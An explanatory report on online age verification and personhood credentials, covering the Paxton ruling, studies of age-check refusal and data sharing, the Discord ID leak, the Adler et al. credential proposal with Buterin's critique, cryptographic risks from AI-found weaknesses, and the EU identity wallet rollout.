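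In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that states may keep sexual material from children if it is obscene from a child's point of view, and may use ordinary means to do so, such as asking for proof of age. The majority held that adults' right to see the material doesn't include a right to avoid proving their age, and that the burden on adults was only a side effect of a rule aimed at children.

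Because of that conclusion, the Court reviewed the law under "intermediate" scrutiny, which did not require Texas to show that no less restrictive method would work. In 2012, South Korea's Constitutional Court had considered whether less restrictive methods would work, and the real-name rule failed on that point. The challengers in Texas had suggested filters on children's devices, but the majority held that Texas could choose age checks even if filters worked as well or better.

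The majority spent one paragraph on privacy. It reasoned that visitors show their proof only to the website or its contractor, and that both have "every incentive to assure users of their privacy". It added that pornography has always carried a stigma, but this has never exempted the industry from regulation.

Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, disagreed that the check was like showing ID at the door of a club, because a website operator might sell the information, lose it to hackers or have to surrender it under a subpoena. She wrote that fear of this would keep some adults away. She would have required Texas to use the method that restricted adults least, though she thought the law might pass even that test because keeping children away from things on the internet is hard. She also cited a lower court's finding that checks cost a site at least $40,000 per 100,000 visitors.

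EFF, which opposed the ruling, points out that its reasoning covers only certain sexual material, not age limits in general. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* suggests that the ruling may still lead to more age laws. The ruling offers less support for a law requiring people to prove they are human before discussing politics. States may keep some sexual material from children, but they may not keep political argument from any similar group. McIntyre's case would also be an obstacle to such a law if the check revealed the speaker's name.

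### How many adults refuse

The majority called proof of age a "modest burden". *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how adults respond to age checks. The researchers recruited 1,635 adults through advertisements on Reddit, Meta's services and a network of adult sites, telling them the study was about R-rated romantic film clips. Before seeing the clips, each participant had to prove their age to "AgeGuardian", a company the researchers had invented, using a method the software chose at random. The software appeared to upload people's documents and faces, but no picture left their devices.

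| Method | Share who completed it |
|---|---|
| Ticking a box | 99% |
| Age estimate from an email address | 86% |
| Age estimate from a face | 51% |
| Government ID | 23–27% |
| Government ID with a check for a live face | 18% |

The range for government ID covers three versions of the request. The completion rate was 23% when AgeGuardian made no promise about the data, 24% when it promised to use the data only for checking age, and 27% when it also promised to delete identifying information. These differences were too small to rule out chance.

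Because the researchers assigned the methods at random, their ranking is good evidence, but the percentages are a poor guide to what would happen on a real site. Participants had never heard of AgeGuardian and would miss only a few film clips if they refused. Somebody with ten years of friends and messages on a social network would have much more reason to comply, though that would not make them comfortable with the check.

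Even so, an ID check could lose more people through refusal than through technical failure. In the earlier example, a site with 10 million members lost 200,000 of them to a stricter check. If people refused at only a tenth of the rate Lin and colleagues found for government ID, the site would lose about 750,000.

British visitors behaved similarly when the checks were real. The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks* reports a sharp fall in visits from 25 July 2025 and a surge in the use of virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a visitor appear to be in another country. So some of the missing visitors had only hidden their location. The fall also includes children, whom the law was meant to keep out, so we can't tell from traffic figures alone how many adults gave up.

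### One company behind most US checks

*Papers, Please* is the most detailed study of what US age checks collect. In August 2025, Minocha and colleagues visited a list of the million most popular websites from addresses in Georgia and Texas, which required age checks, and New York, which did not. Their software searched each home page for signs of known age-check companies. After excluding sites that failed to load from any of the three states, they had about 780,000 to compare.

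When the researchers visited these sites from Georgia, they found an age-check company on 1,650 of them, compared with 1,602 from Texas and 619 from New York. Nearly two-thirds of the sites with a check in Georgia had none when visited from New York. Whether a person has to go through an age check therefore depends on where they live or appear to live.

Yoti ran on more than 60% of the sites with a detectable check in Georgia and Texas. This figure counts websites, not visitors. In Georgia, 915 of Yoti's 991 sites matched patterns that the researchers link to two companies, Hammy Media and Multi Media, LLC, which run large pornography sites. Yoti's high share there therefore reflects two very large customers more than wide adoption by separate businesses. This concentration matters to the sites' users because one break-in or court order could reach data from hundreds of sites.

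In Georgia or Texas, software detected a check on only about 14% of sites that label themselves as adult. It missed some because it examined only home pages and couldn't detect checks that appear after a login. When the researchers inspected 200 such sites by hand, they found checks on 48 (24%), including 16 that the software had missed. Children, and adults who refuse a check, can easily find a site without one.

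### What Yoti receives and shares

The researchers then used Yoti as ordinary visitors would, and examined the code and traffic in their own browsers. As soon as a check begins, the browser contacts outside services to look up the visitor's network address and approximate location. The operators of those services can tell that someone at that address has started a Yoti check.

When Yoti estimates a person's age from their face, it also receives their device's model, operating system, memory, processor type and connection speed. Combined with the network address, these details are probably enough to recognise the same device again. Yoti may use some of them to detect fraud, but few of them help to judge how old a face looks.

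To check a driver's licence, Yoti sends the name, licence number, birth date and other details to an association of state licensing authorities. Where a state doesn't allow that, Yoti uses a data broker. Its privacy policy also lists a company that may receive a person's name, address, birth date and Social Security number.

When someone verifies by card, Yoti asks their bank to approve a charge of about 40 cents that it never collects, so the bank sees Yoti's name. Stripe, the payment company, also received the address of the website the person wanted to visit, so it could connect a cardholder with a pornography site. *Papers, Please*, the Georgia Tech team's own summary, reports that Yoti says it has fixed this, but the team has not confirmed it.

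Yoti strongly denies the study's findings on data collection and sharing and has called for them to be withdrawn, Kotaku reports. The evidence is strongest on what data left the browser, because the researchers recorded it. They couldn't see Yoti's servers, so they don't know whether the company uses the device details to track people or how promptly it deletes photographs.

Even the recorded traffic is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's assumption that visitors deal only with a website and its contractor. Yoti had filed a brief in the case, and Justice Samuel Alito mentioned the company during the hearing as one with high privacy standards. A contractor may want to protect its customers' privacy and still pass their details to half a dozen other companies to check them.

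### Checks that have nothing to do with age

The New York results are also evidence of identity checks that no age law requires. Some spillover from other states' age laws is likely, but these figures can't separate it from checks against fraud. According to Georgia Tech's summary, other states' laws appear to cover most of the sites with checks in New York, and those laws have spilled over into the state. But in the paper, fewer than a tenth of the sites with checks labelled themselves as adult. The most common verification company was ID.me, on nearly 90 sites, and the researchers suspect that those sites were confirming identities for other purposes.

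Companies that check ages also work for mainstream services. Kotaku names PlayStation, Meta and TikTok among the clients of one such company, Yoti. A platform could use the same supplier to ask for proof that an account belongs to a person, and users would then depend on the two kinds of record being kept carefully apart. Reddit's chief executive wanted to know only that a person was using the account, but that limit does little to protect a member who has already shown a passport to satisfy an age law.

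### The Discord leak

According to the chat service Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), an intruder broke into the systems of 5CA, a customer-support contractor, and tried to extort money from Discord. Discord said the intruder may have obtained photographs of government ID belonging to about 70,000 users. The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million photographs, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. They had a reason to exaggerate because they wanted a ransom, and Discord had a reason to give a low estimate.

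The intruder may also have taken names, usernames, email addresses, IP addresses and messages to support staff. Most people on Discord know one another by username, so anyone who had both a username and that person's passport could identify who was behind the pseudonym.

The contractor had the documents because it reviewed appeals about age. People appeal when they think a service has judged their age wrongly, so each mistake can produce another stored document. An adult mistaken for a child by a face estimate might have had to send a passport that other adults were not asked for. Yoti says it deletes data from most checks as soon as they finish, but it may keep a document for up to 28 days if a website wants a person to review it.

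In 2026 Discord tested another supplier, Persona, on a small number of users and said the information they submitted could be stored for up to seven days (Fortune, 2026). A shorter storage period limits how much a thief can take at once, though it doesn't protect people whose documents are still stored when a break-in happens. A company that receives 10,000 documents a day and keeps each for a week holds about 70,000 at any time, compared with 3.65 million if it keeps them for a year.

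### False faces and wrong refusals

An online selfie check relies on a picture from a device that the user controls. Minocha and colleagues replaced their camera's picture with a prepared selfie, and Yoti accepted it despite security features meant to prevent this. The method still worked on the version that was current in February 2026.

The researchers used a photograph of a real person, so they didn't test whether Yoti can recognise an AI-made face. But an AI-made picture could reach Yoti in the same way, and the check would then depend on software detecting that the face was artificial, which gets harder as image generators improve. The researchers know of no reliable fix except hardware that certifies a picture as it is taken, which browsers usually can't use. This is a good argument for a device like the Orb, where the company that runs the check also controls the camera, although people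 have to travel to the device.

Services can make a fake harder to use by testing for a live face, for example by asking the person to move. Ofcom found that some services skipped this test. The test doesn't stop an attacker who can substitute video as well as a picture. It may also put off honest people, since the ID check with a live-face test had the lowest completion rate in Lin and colleagues' experiment.

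Face estimates also go wrong for people who aren't cheating. No software can tell from a face whether somebody turned 18 last week, so Ofcom advises services to set a "challenge age" above the legal limit. If a site sets it at 25, a 20-year-old who looks 20 has to prove their age another way. This keeps out more children, but young adults have to show documents more often than older ones, and those without ID may be unable to get in.

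Error rates may also vary with skin tone, sex or disability, and an average can hide the differences. Suppose a check wrongly rejects 1% of most adults but 10% of a group that makes up a twentieth of the population. The overall error rate is then 1.45%, so the company could truthfully advertise that it accepts more than 98% of adults. Ofcom lists fairness among its four criteria for a highly effective check, but a service can judge fairness only by measuring each group's error rate.

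Some people fail before the software estimates anything. Yoti's system first finds the face and waits until the user has positioned it properly, which could be difficult for someone who is blind or can't hold a phone steady. Error rates that count only completed pictures leave out these failures.

### People who have no ID

About 800 million people have no official ID, according to the World Bank presentation *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone* (Eichholtzer, 2026). The figure was 850 million in 2021 and a billion in 2017. Most of them live in low-income countries and sub-Saharan Africa, so British and US age-verification laws affect few of them. A worldwide site that required an ID document from every member would exclude many more.

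The total overstates how many adults such a site would turn away. In the 2021 data from the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset*, more than half of those without ID were children whose births nobody had registered. But owning a card doesn't always let someone prove their identity online. Eichholtzer puts the number of people without access to an online digital ID at more than 2.8 billion, including 1.8 billion adults. Even people who own a digital ID may not use it. In Vietnam, 70% of people own one, but under 20% have used it.

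Among adults without ID in low-income countries, 46% told the World Bank that they lacked the papers needed to apply, 44% that the office was too far away and 40% that getting ID cost too much. Women in these countries were eight percentage points less likely than men to have ID. Adults who were poor, rural, under 25 or out of work were also less likely to have it.

Nearly 40% of people without ID reported trouble getting a SIM card or phone service, which limits the use of a phone number as a substitute for ID. If a country requires ID for every SIM card, phone checks and ID checks depend on the same document. This weakens the case for the SIM rules that the Cambridge researchers suggested, at least where many people have no ID.

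Homeless people in rich countries can have the same difficulty if their ID card is lost or stolen. A replacement may cost money and require an address or another document. The World Bank found 63 countries that issue a first ID free, but only 15 that replace it free in all circumstances.

### People who have ID but fear showing it

Undocumented migrants lack permission to live in the country where they live, but they may have valid passports, and a site that accepts foreign passports could let them in. The risk that their names and addresses will reach the immigration authorities may still keep them away.

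There is some basis for that fear. Immigration officers have obtained names, email addresses and call records from internet companies. Under its privacy policy, Yoti can give information to law enforcement and other authorities when the law requires it, and may have to keep data longer for the same reason. Age-check data could reach an immigration agency this way, but the policy isn't evidence that it has. Someone deciding whether to upload a passport can't check whether this has happened, and has far more to lose than the website if they guess wrong.

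Some refugees fled without papers. Others have a passport that will expire, and to renew it they would have to approach the government they escaped. If they don't, a site that accepts only current passports would exclude them.

A transgender person's ID may show a former name or a photograph that no longer resembles them. The outdated photograph can cause a face match to fail, and a stranger then has to review the case. Even if the person passes, the reviewer learns something they may have kept from colleagues or family. Facebook made the mistake of restoring an account under the name on the ID. A website that receives only a yes or no can't do that, but the age-check company still has the document.

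These two groups need different remedies. Cheaper cards and closer offices help people who can't get a document, but don't help people who are afraid to upload one. Promises to delete uploads are meant for the second group, but they made little difference in Lin and colleagues' experiment, where most of those who refused probably did own ID.

To check age, a site can offer both groups an estimate based on their face, which requires no papers or name. This still excludes people who won't show their face or who look too young. A site that wants to limit each person to one account can't use a face estimate, because knowing that somebody is about 40 doesn't show whether they already have an account.

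## The personhood credential proposal of 2024 and its critics

A personhood credential would let a site limit each person to one account without seeing their face or identity documents. An issuer verifies the person once, and after that each site learns only that an issuer it trusts has accepted them. When Adler and colleagues set out the idea in August 2024, they noted that cryptographers had been working on anonymous credentials since the 1980s, but they thought AI had made the need urgent.

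The paper has 32 authors from about two dozen organisations. Three worked at OpenAI and one at Microsoft, companies whose products add to the problem. Others came from digital-identity software firms, a cryptocurrency investment firm, non-profit groups, and universities including Oxford and MIT. They thanked an employee of Tools for Humanity, which develops World, and disclosed that company's link to OpenAI through Sam Altman. They wrote that they did not endorse any particular system. Some of their employers could still gain if credentials were widely adopted, though the paper itself raises many of the critics' objections.

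### Two limits of AI

The proposal relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline, which keeps software from obtaining a credential, and unable to break the best cryptography, which keeps it from forging one. Co-author Tobin South said in MIT News' *3 Questions* that "AIs can't turn up at the DMV", the office that issues American driving licences.

An issuer could meet the offline requirement by accepting a passport sent from home, because its holder must have gone through some in-person steps to get it. This spares people a journey, but the issuer then has to tell a real passport from a fake. Many passports contain a chip with data that the state has digitally signed, which is hard to fake. American driving licences usually have no such chip, and AI can produce a convincing photograph of a licence.

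Adler and colleagues set two requirements for any system:

- An issuer gives each person at most one credential. It checks for an earlier one, and it either makes credentials expire or checks from time to time that the original holder still has them.
- Each site sees a different pseudonym for the same person. Nobody can use the credential to connect these pseudonyms, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records.

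### How a credential works

Several designs would meet the two requirements. To see how a common one works, suppose a nurse called Ruth wants to write about her hospital on a forum and play on a chess site.

1. Ruth's phone picks a long random number, *s*, and keeps it secret.
2. Ruth shows her ID to an issuer, say a licensing office. The office checks that nobody has used that ID number to get a credential before, and adds it to a list of used numbers.
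3. The phone sends the office a hidden form of *s*, which works like a sealed envelope. The office can't read *s*, and Ruth can't later swap it for another number. The office adds a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the office can make.
4. When Ruth joins the forum, her phone computes a pseudonym, H(*s*, forum). H is a hash function, which turns any input into a string of fixed length that looks random. The same input always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the input.
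5. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof that an accepted issuer signed a hidden form of *s*, and that the pseudonym comes from that same *s* and the forum's name. The forum can check the proof without seeing *s*, the envelope or the signature.
6. The forum looks for the pseudonym in its records. If it finds no match, it opens an account.

At the chess site, Ruth's phone computes H(*s*, chess), which looks unrelated to the first pseudonym. The proof must hide the envelope and signature as well as *s*, because the office has seen both and could recognise them.

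The proof stops people from inventing pseudonyms, and the pseudonym stops Ruth from opening a hundred accounts by proving a hundred times that she is a person. The calculation includes the site's name so that she has a different pseudonym on each site. Otherwise, sites could match their records, as Korean companies can with the CI. The secret also has to be random. If the phone used Ruth's ID number instead, someone could try every possible number until one produced her pseudonym.

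Suppose the forum bans Ruth for posting a colleague's address and puts her pseudonym on a blocked list. If she tries to come back with a new username and email address, her phone will compute the same pseudonym and the forum will refuse her, but her chess account will be unaffected.

| Who | What they know | What the credential doesn't tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing office | Ruth's name, her ID number, and that she has a credential | Where she uses it, or whether she does |
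| Forum | One pseudonym, its posts and the ban | Ruth's name, or that she plays chess |
| Chess site | Another pseudonym and its games | Ruth's name, or that the forum banned her |
| All three together | Everything above | Which licence holder is which forum member or chess player |

They may still find out in other ways. Ruth's network address, browser or posts could identify her, and so could joining the forum a minute after leaving the licensing office. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, points out in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025) that 33 bits of information are enough to single out anyone in the world. A bit is a yes-or-no fact that halves the number of candidates, and 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, slightly more than the world's population. The name of a hospital and the hours when somebody posts supply many of those bits.

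The forum could let each person hold three unlinked accounts by including a number from 1 to 3 in the calculation, as in H(*s*, forum, 2). But banning one account would leave the other two open, so a site has to choose between letting people keep separate pseudonyms and removing an abuser with a single ban.

Adler and colleagues sketch another version, in which the issuer publishes a list of public keys, one for each holder. Each public key has a matching secret key on the holder's phone, and the holder proves that they have one of the secret keys without revealing which. Outsiders can count the keys on the list, so they would notice if an office that serves 5 million people listed 7 million. In the version that uses signatures, they can't see how many credentials an issuer has handed out.

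### Why there should be several issuers

An issuer that gave people as many credentials as they wanted would need few records and have little power over anyone. But one person could collect thousands, so the credentials would do nothing to stop Sybil attacks. A single issuer with a strict limit would stop most of these attacks, but people who objected to its methods would have to accept them or go without a credential. It would also be the only place to replace a lost credential, which would give it a reason to record who held which one.

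Adler and colleagues therefore want several issuers that each allow one credential per person. If a site accepts *k* issuers and allows one account per credential, nobody can open more than *k* accounts with their own credentials. An attacker who wants 10,000 accounts has to recruit at least 10,000/*k* people, which is 3,334 if the site accepts three issuers and 500 if it accepts twenty. The limit also makes credentials scarcer, so people may be less willing to sell them.

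A site can limit how many accounts each person opens by choosing issuers that serve different people, such as two states that each accept only their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same ID card could also check with one another whether someone had already used it. But a person may have gone to the second issuer to avoid dealing with the first, and the check would put the two issuers in contact. Adler and colleagues leave this problem to further research.

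Having several issuers also protects people when one wrongly refuses them or loses their trust, because they can try another. This works only if sites accept the other issuers' credentials, and a site that can reach nearly all its users through one issuer has little reason to accept more.

### The problems the paper raises itself

Adler and colleagues list four areas of concern: access, free expression, the power of issuers and sites, and resistance to attack and error. They suggest checks such as audits, published code and democratic oversight, but don't claim to have solved these problems.

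Lost phones are the hardest access problem. If Ruth loses hers, the office knows that she has a credential but not which one, so it can't cancel it. If it gives her another, anyone who pretends to have lost a phone can get two. The office could record which credential belongs to whom, but that would reduce privacy. It could instead make credentials expire after, say, 30 days and refuse replacements until then, but Ruth could be shut out for up to a month. Backup codes would help people who had saved them.

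Issuers and sites could also use their control over credentials for their own ends. An issuer might decide which sites may use its credentials, as India's government does with Aadhaar, its biometric identity system. A site might accept only the issuer that suits its business. A dishonest site could tell users that their credential needs renewing and ask for a photograph of their passport. The cryptography can't prevent this, because the user would send the photograph separately from the credential. A standard renewal procedure would at least make an unusual request easier to recognise.

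An issuer could also cheat by creating credentials for people who don't exist. Buterin imagines an intelligence agency issuing millions of false identities, all of which would give sites valid proofs. A published list of keys would expose a crude fraud, but 50,000 extra entries in a country of 50 million would be easier to hide.

### Buterin's case against one identity per person

Buterin agrees that zero-knowledge proofs solve a serious privacy problem, but he objects to limiting each person to one identity. He expects that social networks, acting in their own interest, would usually allow each person only one account under one fixed pseudonym. Today an ordinary person can open about five Google accounts fairly easily. A perfectly private credential could therefore leave people with fewer pseudonyms than they have now.

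If Ruth already uses the forum under her own name and can't open a second account, she can't write about her hospital there anonymously. Her colleagues would recognize her from her profile, even though the credential doesn't reveal her identity to the forum. Adler and colleagues can answer that the forum could allow several accounts or accept several issuers, but both remedies depend on the forum. Adler and colleagues leave open whether some uses justify a right to hold several verified accounts. Without such a right, Buterin's prediction about how networks would behave still applies.

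His second argument is that a government could force someone to hand over *s*, then compute their pseudonym for any site and look for it in that site's records. Today, someone forced to list their accounts can leave one out and hope nobody notices. Buterin notes that the United States had begun requiring visa applicants to make their social-media accounts public, and that employers could make similar demands.

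One remedy is to make each pseudonym depend on a second secret that the site holds. Then neither the user nor an official who has seized the user's phone can reconstruct the pseudonym without the site's help. Buterin thinks this would make coercion harder but not impossible, since an official could order the site to help.

A fixed limit above one doesn't satisfy him either. If everyone knows the limit is five identities per person, an official can demand all five. A person could claim to have used only two, and the official couldn't easily disprove it without the secret *s*, but this gives some protection only as long as *s* stays hidden.

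Buterin would prefer a system in which *N* identities cost *N*². He reasons that somebody with ten times the resources can buy ten times the votes and also gains ten times as much from each vote, for a hundredfold advantage, so the cost should rise at the same rate. If the first identity costs 25 cents, ten would cost $25 in total and 10,000 would cost $25 million, compared with $2,500 at a flat price. This would make large numbers of identities too expensive for an attacker while still letting ordinary people afford a spare one or two.

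A seller can't charge that price without knowing which earlier identities belonged to the same buyer. Buterin thinks a mixture of passports, online accounts, iris scans and personal recommendations comes close, since most people have some of these and each extra one takes more effort to get. People who can't use one method, such as a stateless person without a passport or someone with damaged eyes, can use another. And because nobody can tell how many identities a person has, nobody can be sure of having extracted them all.

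This is close to the system of several issuers that Adler and colleagues propose, but they want sites to be able to enforce a firm limit, whereas Buterin wants the limit to stay unclear. An unclear limit protects Ruth better but makes it harder for a site to know how many votes an attacker can cast. Buterin warns that his system would fail if any one kind of ID came close to universal use, because sites could then demand that ID alone.

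### What civil-liberties groups and users fear

Many privacy and civil-liberties groups object to biometric systems, especially those without strong safeguards, partly because outsiders can't easily check a scanner for backdoors and because separate databases can be combined. Aadhaar's operators say they don't store religion or caste with people's fingerprints and iris scans, but critics reply that the records could be linked to databases that include this information. Adler and colleagues answer that a credential need not involve biometrics. The alternatives, ID documents and vouching, also have drawbacks.

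A credential could also spread to places where people would not accept an ID check. India's Supreme Court ruled that banks could not require customers to provide Aadhaar details to open an account. Adler and colleagues ask whether similar limits should apply to a state-issued credential that reveals no name. Without such limits, a website that could never have demanded a passport might demand proof of personhood, which would still shut out people who can't get a credential.

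Ide and Sharma (2025), in a paper also called *Personhood Credentials*, interviewed 23 people, mostly in the United States and Europe. They showed participants a video about the credentials, went through six uses such as banking and social media, and asked them to sketch improvements. Participants worried about the power of issuers, unclear rules, fake credentials and misuse of anonymity. One correctly reasoned that World must keep something from an iris scan if it can recognise a person later.

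Most participants trusted governments more than companies or non-profit groups to issue credentials, but one called a government credential for social media "another layer of surveillance". Unlinkable pseudonyms are supposed to prevent that surveillance, yet a person without training can't check that they do. Adler and colleagues also list this as an unsolved problem. Telling people the mathematics is sound may not reassure them, and somebody who wrongly believes the state can trace their pseudonym will keep quiet.

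Participants also saw benefits. One earned money from online surveys and thought bots were taking spots that would have gone to her, and another was tired of meeting bots in games. Some wanted regular face or fingerprint checks to stop people from sharing credentials. One suggested blocking use from unfamiliar places, which would shut out Tor users and travellers.

Ide and Sharma interviewed only 23 people, of whom 87% had a university degree and 65% had a background in technology. They did not set out to interview dissidents or people without papers, so their study is better evidence of what confuses educated users than of what frightens people at risk.

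### Do unverified speakers come to look suspect?

Adler and colleagues use an argument from economics to explain why honest operators of AI agents would verify them voluntarily. If verification is easy, operators with nothing to hide will do it, and those who don't will start to look suspicious. They treat this as an advantage for agents, but the same process produces a risk they concede elsewhere, that readers may discount what people write or call it disinformation if those people choose not to verify.

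Take a forum with 900 real people and 100 fake accounts, and suppose that no fake ever gets a credential.

| Real people who verify | Unverified real people | Unverified fakes | Chance that an unverified account is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 20% | 720 | 100 | 12% |
| 80% | 180 | 100 | 36% |
| 95% | 45 | 100 | 69% |

The 45 people in the last row haven't changed their behavior, but a reader who ignores every unverified account will now be right more than two-thirds of the time. The harm is small while few people have credentials and grows as more people get them. Making verification optional, as co-author Nouran Soliman suggests in the interview with MIT News, doesn't prevent this.

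But anonymous speakers also come under suspicion when no credentials exist. If the number of fakes on this forum rose from 100 to 900, half of all accounts would be fake, and a credential would let Ruth show that she was real. So the argument is sound for people who can't get a credential or don't dare to, but anonymous speakers who can get one may be better off.

A site has some control over how credentials affect unverified users. It could use credentials to limit votes, for instance, without showing a badge beside posts. Adler and colleagues suggest that sites might label or promote verified accounts, or let readers filter out the rest. Each of these would reduce the reach of unverified users. Verification may also not end suspicion among users. Adler and colleagues expect that if verified people keep behaving badly, others may press members to reveal more about themselves.

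### Does a ban become permanent?

A person who loses an account today can usually open another. This helps abusers, but also people banned by mistake, such as the drag performers Facebook suspended. If each person had one credential and each credential allowed one account, people banned by mistake could not come back. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that accidental rule-breakers could suffer, and that sites could enforce controversial rules more effectively.

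The ban lasts only as long as the person keeps the same secret. If Ruth tells the office that she has lost her phone and gets a credential with a new *s*, she will appear on the forum under a new pseudonym. An issuer that replaces secrets easily therefore undermines bans, but a strict one locks out people who really have lost their phones. If there are several issuers, she could also return with a credential from another one. Even so, bans would be much harder to escape than they are now.

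A site could also use pseudonyms that change after a set period, as Porcelli describes. If the phone computed H(*s*, forum, 2027), Ruth would get a new pseudonym in January 2028 and the ban would lapse. But every other member could also open another account each January, unless the forum made people verify their old accounts again. A simpler remedy is a proper appeal, which the forum could offer without knowing her name.

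The ban also shouldn't follow Ruth elsewhere, because the chess site sees a different pseudonym. In this respect a credential is better than a phone number or email address, which sites can compare. But the protection depends on what counts as one site. If a company's ten services all use the same name in the calculation, they will all see the same pseudonym, and a ban from one can extend to the others.

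### Can a hostile state withhold credentials?

A government could silence its critics by refusing them credentials, without having to break the cryptography. Adler and colleagues give the example of a system that needs special hardware, which a state could keep out of the country or deny to certain groups. South adds that where people must enrol in person, the journey may be dangerous.

If pseudonyms are unlinkable, a state that doesn't know who wrote a post can't single out the writer and refuse them a credential. It can still refuse people it already knows about, or everyone in a region it considers troublesome. The people it knows about may have little anonymity left, but they can still lose their audience. Today, many people use Tor or a VPN to reach foreign sites their government blocks. If a site admits only people with credentials from their own state, those tools won't help anyone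 who has been refused one.

The same government could issue as many credentials as it liked to its own propagandists. A foreign site that accepted the government's credentials would then let in the propagandists and turn away their critics. If the site stopped accepting them, everyone else in the country would lose access too.

Expiry makes the problem worse because people have to return to the issuer to renew their credentials. Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft and loss but require more frequent renewal. A state could silence a new critic within a month if credentials last 30 days, but might have to wait years if they last five. Porcelli finds the same trade-off in his own design, where a state that cancels a person's ID stops them from getting new proofs but can't cancel the ones they already have.

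In response, South proposes a variety of issuers and an open protocol. This helps a dissident who can reach one of the issuers, perhaps through people abroad who will vouch for them, if sites accept that issuer's credentials. A state can ban an iris scanner more easily than it can block a recommendation from a relative in another country. But sites have good reason to distrust an issuer that accepts strangers on a relative's word, since an attacker could use it too.

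The reply to this objection is the weakest of the three. A site can lift a ban or hide a badge, but it can't make a government issue credentials. It can let people take part without a credential, but they will have an audience only if readers haven't learned to ignore unverified accounts.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

The assumption that AI can't break cryptography also looks weaker than it did in 2024. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

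According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. They don't affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the US standards institute, which use different mathematics designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads this as a strong sign that a general collapse is not imminent. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had backed the US government's call for a faster move.

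In 2024, Adler and colleagues wrote that nobody, human or AI, knew an efficient way to solve certain mathematical problems on which cryptography relies. This careful wording describes only what people knew at the time. Software's lack of a body will remain an obstacle at a licensing office, but the mathematical obstacle lasts only until someone finds an efficient solution. AI has now found weaknesses in systems that people use. This doesn't mean that anyone can forge a personhood credential today, but outsiders can't tell which designs are at risk until they know which algorithms are weak.

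Anyone who could forge an issuer's signature could create unlimited credentials without visiting an office. Forged signatures on passport chips would let software enrol with any issuer that accepted passports remotely. Issuers could recover from both by changing algorithms and starting again, but sites would have fake members in the meantime.

A leak of old secrets would be worse, because new algorithms would protect future accounts but couldn't make old ones unlinkable again. In the version with a published list of public keys, an attacker who worked out the secret keys could compute each holder's pseudonym at every site. With the sites' records, the attacker could also link a person's accounts, including old ones. Buterin describes a version that publishes the hash H(*s*) instead of a public key. Hash functions generally rely on different mathematics from public-key systems, so a weakness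 in one need not expose the other.

Newer algorithms can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July 2026, researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme built to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use, but it is a reason to design credentials so that issuers can replace every part. That includes the zero-knowledge proofs, because a forged proof would work as well as a forged signature.

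Replacing a broken signature scheme would require everyone to go back to their issuer and show identity documents or have their eyes scanned again, including people who had begun criticising the government since they enrolled. They couldn't exchange old credentials for new ones online, because the issuer could no longer tell which old ones were genuine.

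## State wallets and browser tokens in 2026: who is let in and who is not

Adler and colleagues left open who would issue personhood credentials. In the European Union, governments could issue them, because a 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer residents a free digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. Browser makers are working on a different kind of token, which people would get through a phone number, a subscription or an account they already have. Some people could get only one of the two, and some could get neither.

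### The EU wallet and its deadline

The wallet is a phone app. It will hold digital versions of documents such as an identity card, a driving licence or a disability certificate, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). Its core is a state-signed credential called person identification data (PID), which identifies the app's owner. Porcelli sees the PID as a ready-made basis for counting people, because EU rules require it to be unique within each country. He cites a European Commission paper which concluded that having a PID would be enough to indicate that a user is human, as long as there was a limit on how often they could reuse the proof.

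Few Europeans have a wallet yet. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* reports that, according to the EU's cybersecurity agency, no country had deployed or certified one in early 2026. By mid-September, three of the 27 member states had delivered one, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026), a tracker run by a wallet vendor, covers 37 European countries, including some outside the EU. In late October it still counted three with a wallet, and another eight running public pilots.

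Even a count of three may be too high, because the tracker lists Denmark as "Live / Pending" and the Danish app can so far only verify age and identity. *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet 'd-you'* (Liang, 2026) reports that Germany's wallet will launch on 2 January 2027 with about 40 partners. Sweden planned to put a first version on a test platform in December for organisations to try out.

On 2 December Gatis Ozols, a senior official at the Latvian ministry in charge of the project, said that practically no country would meet the deadline. The Commission was still working out how to certify wallets, and Latvia now expected to launch in the first half of 2027. Governments had been unhappy with the technical rules for months. Euractiv reported that in May many countries, including Germany and France, found "fundamental problems" in one of the Commission's drafts.

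A delay isn't necessarily bad for users. Digital-rights groups warned in September that the safeguards weren't ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

### Why a site can't simply ask the wallet

A forum that wanted to admit only people could ask each visitor's wallet for a PID. It wouldn't need a name or birth date, because the wallet can send just the signed credential and a proof that the phone holds the matching key. But the signature and key would be the same each time, so they would work like a serial number. If Ruth, the nurse in the earlier example, showed the same PID to her hospital forum and her chess site, the two sites could compare records and discover they had the same visitor. If a site passed the PID to the state that issued it, the state could look up her name.

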